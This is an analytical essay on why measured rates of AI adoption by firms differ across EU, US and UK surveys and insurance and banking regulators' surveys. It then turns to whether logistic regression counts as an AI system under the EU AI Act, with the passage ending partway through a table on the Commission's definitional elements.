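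As of early December 2026, the latest EU-wide rate is the 19.95% for 2025, because Eurostat usually publishes its results in December or January. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1310* (2025), which sets the rules for the 2026 survey, keeps the eight items but extends the one on image recognition to videos. It also uses a new version of the EU's industry classification, which could affect comparisons between industries.

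Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 percentage points in a year. Most of that increase is probably real, because the EU list gained no new item in 2026. This makes it more plausible that much of the EU's rise in 2025 was real too.

### A firm that uses only gradient boosting

A European firm whose only AI is a gradient-boosted model should answer yes, because gradient boosting is machine learning and the list includes machine learning used in data analysis. If the model helps decide which customers get a discount, the firm could also tick the item on automating workflows or assisting in decisions.

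In practice, some such firms may answer no. The item's only example of machine learning is deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, not decision trees. An IT manager would probably know that machine learning includes both, but the owner of a small firm might not. The 2026 rules also require separate questions about data analytics, which come before the AI items in the Commission's list. A firm could report its model there and then see no reason to report it again as AI. DBnomics' *Artificial intelligence by NACE Rev. 2 activity* (2025) shows that Eurostat publishes figures for firms that perform data analytics but use neither AI nor more advanced cloud services.

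The European Commission rules include more helpful examples, such as price optimisation for marketing. But these belong to the optional questions about purpose, which firms answer only if they have already ticked a technology, so they don't help a firm that is unsure whether its pricing model is AI.

A firm that uses only logistic regression is harder to classify, because anyone who regards the method as statistics can easily report it under "data analytics". The definition of AI that statistical offices use does not clearly exclude logistic regression. *Artificial Intelligence*, a release by Ireland's Central Statistics Office, describes systems that use technologies such as machine learning to "predict, recommend or make decisions", and a logistic regression that produces a credit score does make a prediction.

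The EU total excludes the financial sector, which countries can choose not to survey, so the invented lender with five systems would not affect the EU rate. The exclusion removes many of the firms most likely to rely on logistic regression or gradient boosting, however the list is worded.

### The OECD's statistical definitions

A legal definition of AI may not be very useful in a questionnaire, and the OECD has not always used its own. The OECD adopted its legal definition in 2019, but Ek and Montagnier note in a review it published in 2021 that there was no official statistical definition. They describe the legal wording as rather abstract for a survey and point out that many respondents skip introductory text. Examples make a definition easier to apply but lengthen the introduction. Eurostat compromised by staying close to the OECD definition and adding examples such as chatbots and warehouse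 robots.

The review also shows how national definitions could change the apparent order of countries within Europe. France's official survey found that 11.4% of firms used AI in 2018, while Denmark's found 6% in 2019. Both covered firms with at least ten employees. France used its broad definition based on cognitive tasks, with decision support as one example, whereas Denmark asked about machine learning and AI. In Eurostat's 2025 survey, Denmark was among the leaders, with more than 35%, and France was far behind. Danish firms may have adopted AI faster in the years between, but the definition probably explains at least part of the earlier French lead.

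The OECD later surveyed firms with the Boston Consulting Group and the business school INSEAD. The questionnaire, printed in the OECD's *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Firms*, defines AI as a system that "displays intelligent behaviour" and acts with some autonomy to achieve specific goals. The definition closely follows one that Statistics Sweden used in 2020, which drew on work by a European Commission expert group. The OECD version adds that such systems process data "using statistical machine learning".

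That phrase makes the survey definition narrower in one respect than the legal one, which does not require any particular technique. A hand-written eligibility rule is a borderline case under the legal text but clearly falls outside the survey definition. Gradient boosting meets both definitions. Logistic regression probably does too, since the description "statistical machine learning" fits it fairly well, and an analyst who would hesitate to call it AI might recognise it from that description.

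The OECD wanted to learn about the experience of firms that already used AI, so it began with screening questions about whether firms used AI in areas such as logistics, recruitment and product design. Only those that did went on to the main questions. A different definition of AI would therefore have changed which firms answered the main questions, whereas in Eurostat's survey it would have changed national adoption rates.

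## Why adoption rates for the same country differ so widely

At the end of 2025, three surveys in the United States found that 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used it, and 78% of the labour force worked for firms that used it. In Britain, two surveys of firms used the same question at about the same time and got 25% and 71%. The definition of AI can't explain the British gap. Much of it must come from which firms took part, who answered for them and how the statisticians averaged the answers.

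### The Federal Reserve's comparison

Allen compared the three American surveys in a note for the Federal Reserve:

| | BTOS | Real-Time Population Survey | Survey of Business Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Someone at the firm | Individual workers | Senior executives |
| What it asks | Whether the firm uses AI in any business function | Whether the person uses generative AI for their job | Which of seven categories of AI technology the firm uses |
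| Responses | About 20,000 | 5,000–6,000 | 1,032 |
| What the rate measures | Share of firms | Share of workers | Share of the labour force at firms with AI |
| Result, late 2025 | 18% | 41% | 78% |

The surveys also cover different technologies. At the invented lender with five systems, the worker survey would count an employee who drafts letters with ChatGPT, but not a loan officer who reads the logistic regression's credit score. The executive survey, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs, covers a much wider range, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and "data processing using machine learning", which describes the lender's gradient-boosted fraud model well.

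Allen thinks the gaps come mostly from the unit each survey counts and the mix of firms it reaches. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees but employ only 27% of workers, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employees employ 56%. These large firms also use AI more, so a rate based on workers will be higher than one based on firms. The BTOS sample closely resembles the population of firms, whereas 27% of respondents to the executive survey worked at firms with at least 250 employees.

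Allen also suggests some causes in how people answer. BTOS respondents may still think the question is about significant use of AI, as it originally was. Executives may feel pressure to report AI use because it makes their firm look efficient. Some BTOS respondents don't know what their firm uses, but Allen doubts that this matters much. Even if all of the 10–11% who answered "do not know" worked at firms with AI, the rate would only rise from 18% to about 29%.

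Employees may also use AI without telling their managers. Allen considers this unlikely to still be a major cause of the differences, since executives already report such high rates. That argument is weak for the BTOS, because the person who fills in the Census Bureau's form at a firm may not know what its staff use, even if the executives in the Atlanta survey know what theirs use.

### How weighting by employees works

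Suppose there are 100 firms, of which 90 have five employees each and 10 have 200 each. Twelve of the small firms and six of the large ones use AI:

firm rate = (12 + 6) / 100 = 18%

employment-weighted rate = (12 × 5 + 6 × 200) / (90 × 5 + 10 × 200) = 1,260 / 2,450 = 51%

Both rates come from the same firms' answers. The employment-weighted rate is higher because the six large adopters employ 1,200 of the 1,260 people who work at firms with AI. It is also more sensitive to large firms' decisions. If one more large firm adopted AI, the firm rate would rise by one percentage point and the employment-weighted rate by eight.

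Weighting by employment had a smaller effect in real data than in the invented example. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that it raised the American rate from 18% to 32% in the BTOS supplement on AI that ended in January 2026. In the example, large firms were more than four times as likely as small ones to use AI, and the real difference was much smaller.

Most of the real increase seems to come from the largest employers. In early 2026, the BTOS rate was around 30% for firms with at least 250 employees and somewhat under 20% for smaller firms. Weighting those rates by each group's share of employment gives only about 25%. For the combined rate to reach 32%, the largest firms in the top group must use AI considerably more than a firm with 300 employees does.

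The supplement shows that weighting explains only 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%, much less than Allen's account suggests. A different choice of weights wouldn't close the rest of the gap. The supplement found some of its highest rates among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, and even there the employment-weighted rate was only 60% to 70%, below the executive survey's average for the whole economy.

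The executive survey's unweighted rate was 69.4%, only about nine points below the weighted one, but it isn't an estimate for American firms in general, because the sample contains so many large firms. About 38% of the firms surveyed had fewer than 50 employees. In the example above, a sample with 38% small firms and 62% large ones would give an unweighted rate of 42%, although the true firm rate is 18%.

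The list of technologies probably explains some of the remaining 46 points. In an earlier Census Bureau supplement, in 2023–24, a list of technologies and a longer reference period together multiplied the rate by 1.76. Multiplying 32% by 1.76 gives 56%. This rough estimate may overstate the list's effect, since large firms are more likely to answer yes without prompting. It still leaves at least 22 points to be explained by differences in which firms took part and who answered for them.

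### Workers who use AI at firms that say they do not

In the 2026 supplement, 23% of firms reported that workers used AI in their tasks, while 18% reported using AI in a business function. Both figures come from the same survey, so sampling and timing can't explain the difference. At least 5% of firms must have reported that workers used AI but that no business function did. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also found firms that had adopted AI without any worker using it for tasks, so the true share is higher.

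The same respondent might reasonably say that the business does not use AI and that its workers do. If one employee at a garden centre uses a chatbot to reword emails, the owner may not think of this as the business using AI in marketing or customer service. A question about workers' tasks reminds the owner of the chatbot and covers unofficial use too.

When firms are weighted by employment, the Census Bureau's 23% becomes 41%, which happens to match the result of the survey of workers. But the Census Bureau's 41% is the share of employees whose firm has at least some workers using AI, while the worker survey's 41% is the share of workers who use generative AI themselves. Both figures could be exactly right for the same group of people only if everybody at those firms used AI and nobody elsewhere did.

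That is very unlikely. In a British government survey from early 2025, firms with AI estimated that on average 30% of their staff used it. If the same were true in the US, the Census figures would imply that about 12% of employees used AI. That share may well have grown since, and the worker survey can include people that employer surveys miss, such as government staff. But the gap is so large that either the people who answer for firms overlook much of their colleagues' AI use, or the worker survey overstates it.

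### British surveys

British estimates vary even more, partly because so many organisations produce them:

| Survey | Fieldwork or publication | Firms covered | Who answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government telephone survey, first wave | February–May 2025 | At least 5 employees, finance included | Person responsible for technology | 16% |
| Office for National Statistics | December 2025 | All sizes, finance excluded | Not specified | 25% |
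| Government telephone survey, second wave | January–April 2026 | Representative sample of businesses | Not specified | 32% |
| British Chambers of Commerce | Published March 2026 | About 94% small and medium-sized | Not specified | 54% |
| Decision Maker Panel | November 2025–January 2026 | Whole economy | Senior executives | 71%, employment-weighted |

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has the longest regular series of adoption rates. Its fortnightly survey of businesses recorded a rate of 10% in September 2023 and 25% in December 2025, according to the ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026). The survey leaves out finance and insurance, agriculture, energy supply and the public sector. It gives firms a list of technologies instead of a definition of AI, and counts a firm as an adopter if it uses at least one of them.

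The latest detailed analysis, for June 2026, has a headline rate of 35%, ten points higher than six months earlier, partly because the new figure covers only firms with ten or more employees. The ONS left out the smallest firms because a few of them can carry so much weight that they distort the total. *More than Just Plug & Play*, a conference presentation by Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) based on ONS data, puts the smallest firms' rate at 24.3% in late 2025. By June 2026 it was 28%. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the rate rose from 44% to 49%. The real increase was therefore probably about four or five points, and the rest came from leaving out the smallest firms.

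The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) started the government's telephone survey. For the first wave, interviewers spoke to 3,500 firms taken from a commercial database. They asked for the person in charge of technology and checked that this person knew what the firm used. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* acknowledges that this method can't detect AI that staff use without approval. The survey found an adoption rate of 16%, while the ONS rate was 20% in June 2025.

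Timing may account for most of that four-point difference. The ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2025) reports that the ONS rate rose by three points between June and September 2025, or about one point a month. The interviews took place one to four months before the ONS's June survey. The two surveys had different samples and questions, but their results roughly agreed at this stage.

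Two UK surveys of AI adoption recorded different increases between 2025 and 2026. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) describes a second wave of 3,503 telephone interviews. The rate doubled to 32%, according to *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026). The ONS rate for all firms probably rose by only about nine percentage points between June 2025 and June 2026, judging by its figures for different sizes of firm. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because a simple random sample of 3,500 firms has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Respondents may now count more of their everyday software as AI, or the firms that agreed to an interview in 2026 may have been more interested in the subject.

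The UK government's *UK business data survey 2026* (2026), carried out between October 2025 and January 2026, covers AI within a wider set of questions on how firms use, store and share data. It found that large businesses were more likely to report wider use of data and AI. Questions about data might remind a firm of a statistical pricing model that it would not mention in a survey about new technology.

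### The same question with answers of 25% and 71%

The highest British figure in the table comes from the Decision Maker Panel, a monthly Bank of England survey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) combines it with similar panels in the US, Germany and Australia. Executives in all four panels reported which of these AI technologies their business currently used: data processing with machine learning, image processing with machine learning, text generation with large language models, visual content creation, robotics, autonomous vehicles and "other".

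The ONS (2026) questionnaire for June 2026 has the same question and list as the panel's. A firm that uses gradient boosting could tick the same box in both surveys, and a firm with only a logistic regression would be equally unsure how to answer either one. The ONS also collected the data for its 25% figure in December 2025, in the middle of the panel's fieldwork. This leaves differences in the weighting, the firms and the respondents as possible explanations for the 46-point gap.

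Yotzov and colleagues describe their results as shares of firms, so the weighting is easy to miss. According to a note under their chart, the American, British and German rates are weighted by employment, while the Australian rate is not. The ONS repeats the 78% and 71% as shares of firms in its article on AI.

Weighting by employment raises the American rate from 18% to 32%. Raising the ONS rate of 25% in the same proportion gives a rough estimate of 44%, which is also the ONS rate for firms with at least 250 employees. On this estimate, weighting explains about 19 points of the 46-point gap.

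The absence of financial firms from the ONS figure explains little more of the gap. Finance and insurance was among the industries with the highest AI use in the Decision Maker Panel, so including it would raise the ONS figure. But if the industry employed one worker in twenty and every firm in it used AI, the weighted rate would rise only from 44% to just under 47%.

Firms in the panel also report more AI use than ONS firms of a similar size. The panel data imply that a firm with 1,000 employees is at most about 15 percentage points more likely to use AI than a firm with ten. If the rate is 71% among firms with 1,000 employees, it would be at least about 56% among firms with ten. Coyle and colleagues give an ONS rate of 27% for firms with 10 to 49 employees.

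Part of the reason may be that the panel attracts unusual firms. Its members volunteer to report their sales, prices and staffing to the Bank of England every month, and to forecast them a year ahead. Firms that can do this easily are probably well organised. Coyle and colleagues found that firms that set targets well are more likely to adopt AI, so a panel of such firms would overstate adoption even if it had the right mix of sizes and industries.

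Yotzov and colleagues defend the panels as representative. They show that sales and employment growth in the American and British panels has followed national statistics for about a decade, including during the pandemic, and that members' forecasts tend to come true. This is good evidence that the panels track booms and recessions. It is weaker evidence that they are representative in their use of technology, since well-managed and badly managed firms can both lose sales in a recession. The researchers also adjust the panel data to have the same average and variability as the official series, so the comparison can't show whether the panel's firms grow faster than others.

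Executives may also answer differently from other staff. Nearly two-thirds of the British panel's respondents are finance directors, and most of the rest are chief executives or other senior managers. Yotzov and colleagues argue that people in these roles are well placed to know what their firm does. They would see the invoices for AI software and hear about projects in several departments, whereas an administrator filling in an ONS form might not know about either.

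But better-informed respondents don't always report higher rates. The telephone survey in early 2025 also looked for well-informed people and checked that they understood their firm's technology. Only 36% of the large firms in that survey used AI, while the Decision Maker Panel's rate was 61% over almost exactly the same months, February to April 2025. The questions were not identical, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison with the ONS, but it suggests that the panel's high rates don't come only from asking people who know more.

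Executives might also count very light use as adoption. Those in the four panels personally used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and about 90% of them said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. These answers are consistent with widespread but shallow adoption. Someone who thinks of AI as a major investment could say that the same firm does not use it.

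The ONS suggests instead that lower estimates tend to reflect direct use by workers or particular departments, while higher ones reflect a broad view of whether a firm uses any AI at all. But its own survey also asks whether the firm uses any AI, and it gives a low figure. The ONS's figures for workers don't fit the explanation either. In mid-2026, 55% of employed and self-employed people said they used AI for work or education, compared with 35% of firms with ten or more employees.

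The German results follow the same pattern as the British ones. The German central bank's panel gave a rate of 65% in January 2026, while Eurostat's survey found that 26% of German firms used AI in 2025. Eurostat used a different list and didn't weight by employment, so the comparison is less exact.

### Business groups, payments and consultants

The British Chambers of Commerce, which represents local business groups, reported that 54% of firms used AI in 2026. IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026) gives earlier figures of 23% for 2023, 25% for 2024 and 35% for 2025. Large firms made up about 6% of respondents, compared with well under 1% of all British firms. This had little effect on the result, because even if every large respondent used AI, the rate among the others would have been (54 − 6) / 94, or 51%.

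A more likely explanation is that firms that answer a business group's survey about AI are more interested in AI than most. The Institute of Directors, another business group, found a similar rate, 49%, in 2025, according to Yotzov and colleagues. They also cite a survey by the London School of Economics and the Confederation of British Industry in which 25% of firms had made specific investments in AI by 2024. That question is stricter, because a firm whose staff only use a free chatbot has not made such an investment.

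Ramp's index counts an American business as an AI user if it pays for AI products through Ramp. This avoids errors from survey respondents who forget or misunderstand, but it misses free tools, AI features included in ordinary software at no separate charge, and models that a firm's own analysts build with free software, such as a gradient-boosted model. On the other hand, a firm with a single subscription counts as an adopter.

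In Britain, the ONS found that free software was the most common way to adopt AI in several industries, including manufacturing, wholesale and retail. If American firms are similar, Ramp misses many AI users among its own customers because it doesn't count free tools. Even so, its rate in December 2025 was more than twice the BTOS figure. Ramp's customers have chosen a modern software product to manage their spending, so they probably adopt other software more readily than the average firm.

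The consultancy McKinsey published one of the highest figures, a 2025 estimate that 88% of organisations use AI in at least one business function (cited by Yotzov and colleagues). The new BTOS question means almost the same thing, but the result is 18%, so the definition of use can't explain much of the difference. McKinsey surveys people at organisations in many countries and doesn't aim to represent the small firms that make up most of the American economy. It also reportedly changed its definition of adoption between some early surveys, which would make its older figures a poor guide to growth.

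### How much the definition matters by itself

The effect of a definition is easiest to see within a single survey, where the respondents and the date stay the same:

| Survey | Narrower definition | Broader definition |
|---|---|---|
| American workers, November 2025 | 12% used generative AI daily in the last week | 41% use it for their job |
| American executives, November 2025 | 54% for large language models | 78% for any listed technology |
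| British firms with ten or more employees, June 2026 | 3.5% use AI extensively | 35% use any AI technology |

Both American results come from Allen, and the executive figures are weighted by employment. Of British firms with AI, only 10% told the ONS that they used it extensively, rather than on a limited basis or only in tests and pilots. A survey that counted only extensive use would therefore put adoption at 3.5%, a tenth of the published rate. The November 2025 change to the BTOS question had a much smaller effect.

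In all but one of these cases, the broader definition covers the same AI systems but requires less use of them. The exception is the list shown to American executives, and even there the narrower figure leaves out image generators and robots as well as statistical models.

The telephone survey gives a better idea of how much borderline systems matter. DSIT's report describes AI very broadly, including "knowledge-based systems" and classic machine learning. Gradient boosting clearly qualifies, logistic regression probably does, and even a lender's hand-written eligibility rule might count as a knowledge-based system. Yet this survey had the lowest rate in the British table. About 85% of the firms with AI used it for natural language processing and text generation, so at most 15% of them, or 2.4% of all firms surveyed, were adopters only because of some other technology.

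Respondents may not have had the full definition in mind, and some firms with statistical models may have answered no because they don't call them AI. The rate could have been much higher if those firms had all answered yes. General business surveys are also poorly suited to measuring this effect because the ONS figures, like the EU total, exclude the financial sector, which the Bank of England surveys separately.

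## Insurers and banks: whether ordinary statistical models count

Insurers set prices with generalised linear models (GLMs), and banks score borrowers with one of them, logistic regression. If counting ordinary statistical models as AI changes adoption rates, it should change them most in finance. American insurance regulators have surveyed four kinds of insurer. Two of the surveys left GLMs out and found adoption rates of 88% and 70%, while the other two included them and found 58% and 92%. The effect of including GLMs can't be worked out from these figures because the surveys also differed in many other ways.

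### Four surveys of American insurers

The surveys come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their work. Groups of states ran them under their legal powers to examine insurers, so firms with an interest in AI are probably less overrepresented than they would be in voluntary surveys. Two state commissioners summarised the results, Gaffney (2023) for the first three surveys in *Life Insurance AI/ML Survey Results* and Humphreys (2025) for the fourth in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*.

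| | Auto | Home | Life | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results published | December 2022 | August 2023 | December 2023 | May 2025 |
| Insurers responding | 193 | 194 | 161 | 93 |
| Do GLMs count as AI? | no | no | yes | yes |
| Use AI, plan to, or explore it | 88% | 70% | 58% | 92% |

The auto survey's definition covered AI and machine-learning algorithms but excluded GLMs and generalised additive models (GAMs). A GAM adds up a separate effect for each input, as a GLM does, but the effects can be curves. For example, a driver's expected claims might fall steeply between ages 18 and 25, stay level for decades and then rise again.

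Gradient boosting normally falls inside the definition, because it is machine learning and neither a GLM nor a GAM. The exception is a model whose trees each have only one split. No tree can then combine two inputs, so the sum of the trees is a separate effect for each input, which is mathematically a GAM. Read literally, the definition would exclude this model but include it if its trees could split on two inputs. Few respondents are likely to have checked for this.

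The NAIC found that 85% of auto insurers used the excluded method, generalized linear models (GLMs), in rate filings, the documents in which they justify their prices to state regulators. The exclusion can't have changed the auto rate much, because 88% of insurers had already said yes. Including GLMs could have added at most 12 percentage points. If the insurers that said no used GLMs as often as the others, the increase would have been 0.12 × 0.85, or about 10 points.

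Including GLMs in the definition could have made more difference for home insurers, 30% of whom said no. If 85% of home insurers, too, used GLMs, the rate would have been at least 85% instead of 70%. The actual share using GLMs may be different.

### Why the four rates cannot isolate the definition

Any insurer that counts as an AI user when the definition excludes generalized linear models also counts when it includes them. A broader definition therefore cannot lower the rate for a given group of insurers, as long as they answer correctly. Life insurers had the broader definition and the lowest rate, so something other than the definition must have lowered their rate.

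By the same reasoning, auto insurers are ahead of life insurers by at least 30 points whether or not GLMs are counted. Including GLMs could only raise the auto rate from 88%, and excluding them could only lower the life rate from 58%. This supports Gaffney's conclusion that life insurers report significantly less use. The figures don't establish whether health insurers are ahead of auto insurers, because the health rate is 92% and the auto rate with GLMs could be anywhere from 88% to 100%.

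The line of business is an obvious reason for the differences. Car insurers handle a steady flow of claims, and most of those surveyed said they used AI for claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC survey*. A life insurer pays at most one death claim per policy, so it has less to gain from automating claims. Life insurers with no plans for AI most often said they saw no compelling business reason for it.

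The surveys may also have asked about different parts of the business. The life results divide AI models among marketing, underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms), pricing and risk management, with no category for claims or fraud detection. The health survey covered ten areas, including both. If the life survey did not ask about claims, a life insurer that used AI only there might have answered no. The health survey's longer list might also have reminded insurers of systems they would otherwise have forgotten.

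The auto results came out within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so chatbots can have contributed very little to the 88%. The health survey, according to the NAIC, ran from November 2024 to January 2025, when many firms were at least exploring chatbots.

The surveys also used different size thresholds. The auto survey included insurers with more than $75 million of premiums in 2020. Life insurers needed at least $250 million of premiums in 2021 and at least 10,000 people covered by new term policies, unless they were "InsurTech" (technology-driven) companies. Health insurers needed $250 million of premiums in 2023, or a significant share of the market in one of the 16 participating states. Large firms generally use more AI, so the higher threshold should have raised the life rate compared with the auto rate, which makes the low life rate more surprising.

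The life and health surveys show how much these other differences can matter. Both included GLMs and used a $250 million threshold, but their results were 34 points apart, nearly three times the largest effect that including GLMs could have had on the auto rate.

GLMs may not have added much to the health rate anyway. Of the 76 insurers selling individual plans, 68 said less than a quarter of their business used GLMs, and Humphreys reports similar answers for other types of plan. Insurers most often named ensemble modelling, which combines many models and includes gradient boosting. Federal law limits the factors health insurers can use to set premiums for individuals and small employers, so they have less use for GLMs than car insurers do.

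Some respondents may also have overlooked their GLMs. No health insurer reported using AI in production to calculate the rating factors behind its premiums, even though a GLM would have counted. Perhaps none used a GLM for this, but actuaries who have worked with GLMs for years might not think to report them in a survey about AI.

### "Use, plan to use, or explore"

All four NAIC rates include insurers that were only planning to use AI or exploring it, so an insurer that had just begun looking into chatbots would count the same as one with 200 models in production. *2025 NAIC Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* reports that 84% of health insurers use AI. If that means current use, insurers that were only planning or exploring account for eight points of the 92%.

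Counting GLMs as AI could change the adoption rate more under a stricter measure. If only 60% of auto insurers had AI other than GLMs in production, including GLMs would raise the rate by at least 25 points, since 85% used them. Under the NAIC's broad measure, the increase cannot exceed 12 points because so many insurers have already said yes for another reason.

To isolate the effect of the definition, regulators would have to ask one group of insurers, at one date, which techniques they had in production. They could then calculate the adoption rate from the same answers with and without GLMs and GAMs. The difference would be the share of insurers that used only those models. A list of techniques would work better than a question about "AI" because insurers could report a GLM without first deciding whether it is AI.

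The regulators may already have some of the data. They know which auto insurers reported not using AI, and could check those insurers' rate filings to see how many used generalized linear models. They could then measure directly how the definition of AI affects the adoption rate among auto insurers, at least for models used in pricing.

### From machine learning to "human intelligence"

In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, run a joint survey that covers banks and insurers. The 2019 and 2022 surveys were about machine learning. The next, reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), was about AI, which it defined as "the simulation of human intelligence by machines". This includes computer systems that can perform tasks demonstrating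 learning, decision-making or problem solving, and other tasks that previously required human intelligence.

The 2024 definition goes beyond machine learning and could cover rules written by hand, such as the hypothetical lender's eligibility rule. Logistic regression has a good claim to count under either description, although a bank could object that a weighted sum does not simulate human intelligence. The NAIC settled the question by naming generalized linear models (GLMs), but under the 2024 definition each firm has to decide for itself.

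Between 2022 and 2024, the share of firms using AI rose from 58% to 75%, while the share planning to use it within three years fell from 14% to 10%. The sum of the two shares, which is closer to the NAIC's measure, rose from 72% to 85%. That is an increase of 13 points, compared with 17 points for use alone, presumably because some of the new users had already been planning to adopt AI in 2022.

The change of definition probably explains little of the rise. A firm would switch from no to yes because of the new wording alone only if it had no machine learning but had other software that it regarded as simulating human intelligence. Nearly all the main types of model that firms reported in 2024 were machine learning. The new wording can't account for chatbots either, because language models are machine learning and would have counted in 2022.

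The mix of firms surveyed could have mattered more. Only 118 firms responded in 2024, including 19 insurers and 18 international banks. About 95% of firms in those two sectors used AI, which implies that about two-thirds of the rest did. If insurers and international banks had made up twice as large a share of the respondents, the overall rate would have been nine points higher, at about 84%, without any firm changing its software. That difference equals about half the rise since 2022. Some of the rise is surely real, but two small surveys with different respondents can't show how much.

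### Removing gradient boosting from the count

Firms in the 2024 survey also reported their use cases, meaning individual applications of AI. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model, at 32% of use cases. Transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, came next at 10%, followed by random forests (which average many decision trees) and single decision trees. Firms also reported linear models, including GLMs.

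In answers to a separate question, foundation models made up 17% of use cases. These are large models, trained on very broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Most of them are transformers, so it is odd that transformers had a smaller share, 10%. This may be because firms classified some of the models they bought as "third-party or proprietary" instead of by technique.

If the regulators had decided that gradient boosting was ordinary statistics, about a third of the use cases would have disappeared. The share of firms using AI might have fallen a great deal or not at all, depending on how many firms had nothing else. Suppose there are 12 firms, and nine of them use AI, which gives the same 75% as the survey. One large bank has 17 use cases and eight small firms have one each. Of the 25 use cases, eight (32%) use gradient boosting:

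| Where the gradient boosting is | Use cases left without it | Firms still using AI | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight at the large bank | 17 of 25 | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| One at each small firm | 17 of 25 | 1 of 12 | 8% |

Both rows have the same total number of use cases and the same number at each firm. They differ only in which firms have the gradient-boosted models. The Bank of England published the share of use cases for the main techniques but not which combination each firm had, so nobody outside the Bank can calculate the real effect on the adoption rate.

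The true answer is probably much closer to the first row. The median firm had nine use cases, and all nine would rarely rely on the same technique. But 56% of the firms using AI had ten or fewer use cases, and some presumably had only one or two. A small lender whose only AI is a boosted credit-scoring model would no longer count as using AI.

The distinction between firms and use cases also affects how to read the 32%. Large British banks had a median of 39 use cases and international banks 49, so each influences the mix of techniques far more than a small firm does. Gradient boosting could be the most common technique among use cases even if most firms didn't use it. The adoption rate, by contrast, counts a bank with 49 use cases the same as a payments company with one.

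If the British regulators adopted the NAIC's exclusion and removed GLMs, the survey would lose less than 10% of its use cases. It gives no percentage for linear models, but they ranked below transformers, so their share must be under 10%. That share may depend more on what firms call AI than on what they run, since banks that regard logistic regression as statistics would not have reported it. In that case, excluding it would change little, but explicitly telling firms to include it could add many use cases.

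### The 2026 survey

The fourth survey ran in July 2026. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) describes it as a voluntary survey on AI and machine learning, including foundation models, generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). Gradient boosting fits that description, but whether logistic regression does is still debatable.

The regulators published the results on 26 October in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The share of firms using AI rose again, from 75% to 86%, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey. The regulators warned that differences in respondents and scope limit comparisons with earlier years.

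The mix of systems has changed much more than the adoption rate. Generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems that firms reported, so everything else, including gradient boosting, shared the remaining 44%. In 2024, gradient boosting accounted for 32 of the 83 percentage points that were not foundation models. If its share of the non-generative systems has stayed the same, it now makes up about 17% of the total:

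44% × 32/83 = 17%

By a rough estimate, excluding gradient boosting would now remove about a sixth of the systems, compared with a third in 2024. The estimate is rough because "generative AI" and "foundation models" are not quite the same category.

A fall in gradient boosting's share from 32% to 17% of systems would not mean that firms had stopped using it. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that the systems firms rated as most important fell from 16% of the total to about 7%, although their number rose, so the total must have more than doubled. Some of that growth comes from having more respondents, but 17% of the new total would still be more gradient-boosted models than 32% of the old one.

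Wraight adds that almost half the firms reported ten or fewer systems, while the ten firms with the most had 43% of the total. If those ten listed every employee's chatbot assistant separately, or combined them all into one entry, generative AI's share could change considerably while the adoption rate stayed at 86%.

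## The EU AI Act and the status of logistic regression

From December 2027, a European bank that scores loan applicants with gradient boosting will have to meet a long list of duties under the EU's AI Act, while one that scores the same people with logistic regression may have none. That depends on whether logistic regression counts as an "AI system" under the Act. The European Commission tried to clarify this in 2025, but banks and campaigners read the key sentence of its guidance in opposite ways.

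### From a list of techniques to one verb

The Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, defined AI partly by technique. An annex listed the methods that counted as AI, including machine learning, general statistical procedures and optimisation methods, as Poretschkin and Naeven explain in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026). Logistic regression would clearly have qualified. Critics objected that a lot of conventional software would have too, and some doubted that lawmakers could update the list as fast as the technology changed.

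In 2022, the member states' governments removed the annex from their version of the text and described the techniques in recitals instead, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law. The recitals gave logistic regression as an example of machine learning. The European Parliament warned in its version that "comparably simpler techniques" such as decision trees might also lead to legal gaps, particularly when combined with machine learning.

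After negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, finance associations tried to narrow Parliament's wording. The European Banking Federation's *Understanding Credit Scoring* (2024), a joint statement by seven associations, proposed adding linear and logistic regression to the simpler techniques. It also proposed inserting the word "only", so that such techniques would raise concerns only in combination with machine learning. The final Act contains neither Parliament's sentence nor the proposed changes.

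The Act entered into force in August 2024. Under Article 3(1), which closely follows the OECD's definition, an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. According to recital 12, this ability can come from machine learning or from logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which use knowledge that people have encoded. The recital excludes systems that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons". Neither the article nor the recital mentions regression.

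### Seven elements, one of them decisive

In its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission divides Article 3(1) into seven elements. A credit score from a logistic regression meets most of them easily:

| Element | Does the credit score meet it? |
|---|---|
| Runs on a machine | Yes |
| Has some autonomy | Yes, it calculates the score by itself once staff enter the data |
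| May adapt after deployment | No, but this element is optional |
| Has explicit or implicit objectives | Yes, to predict default |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Disputed |
| Produces outputs such as predictions | Yes, a probability |
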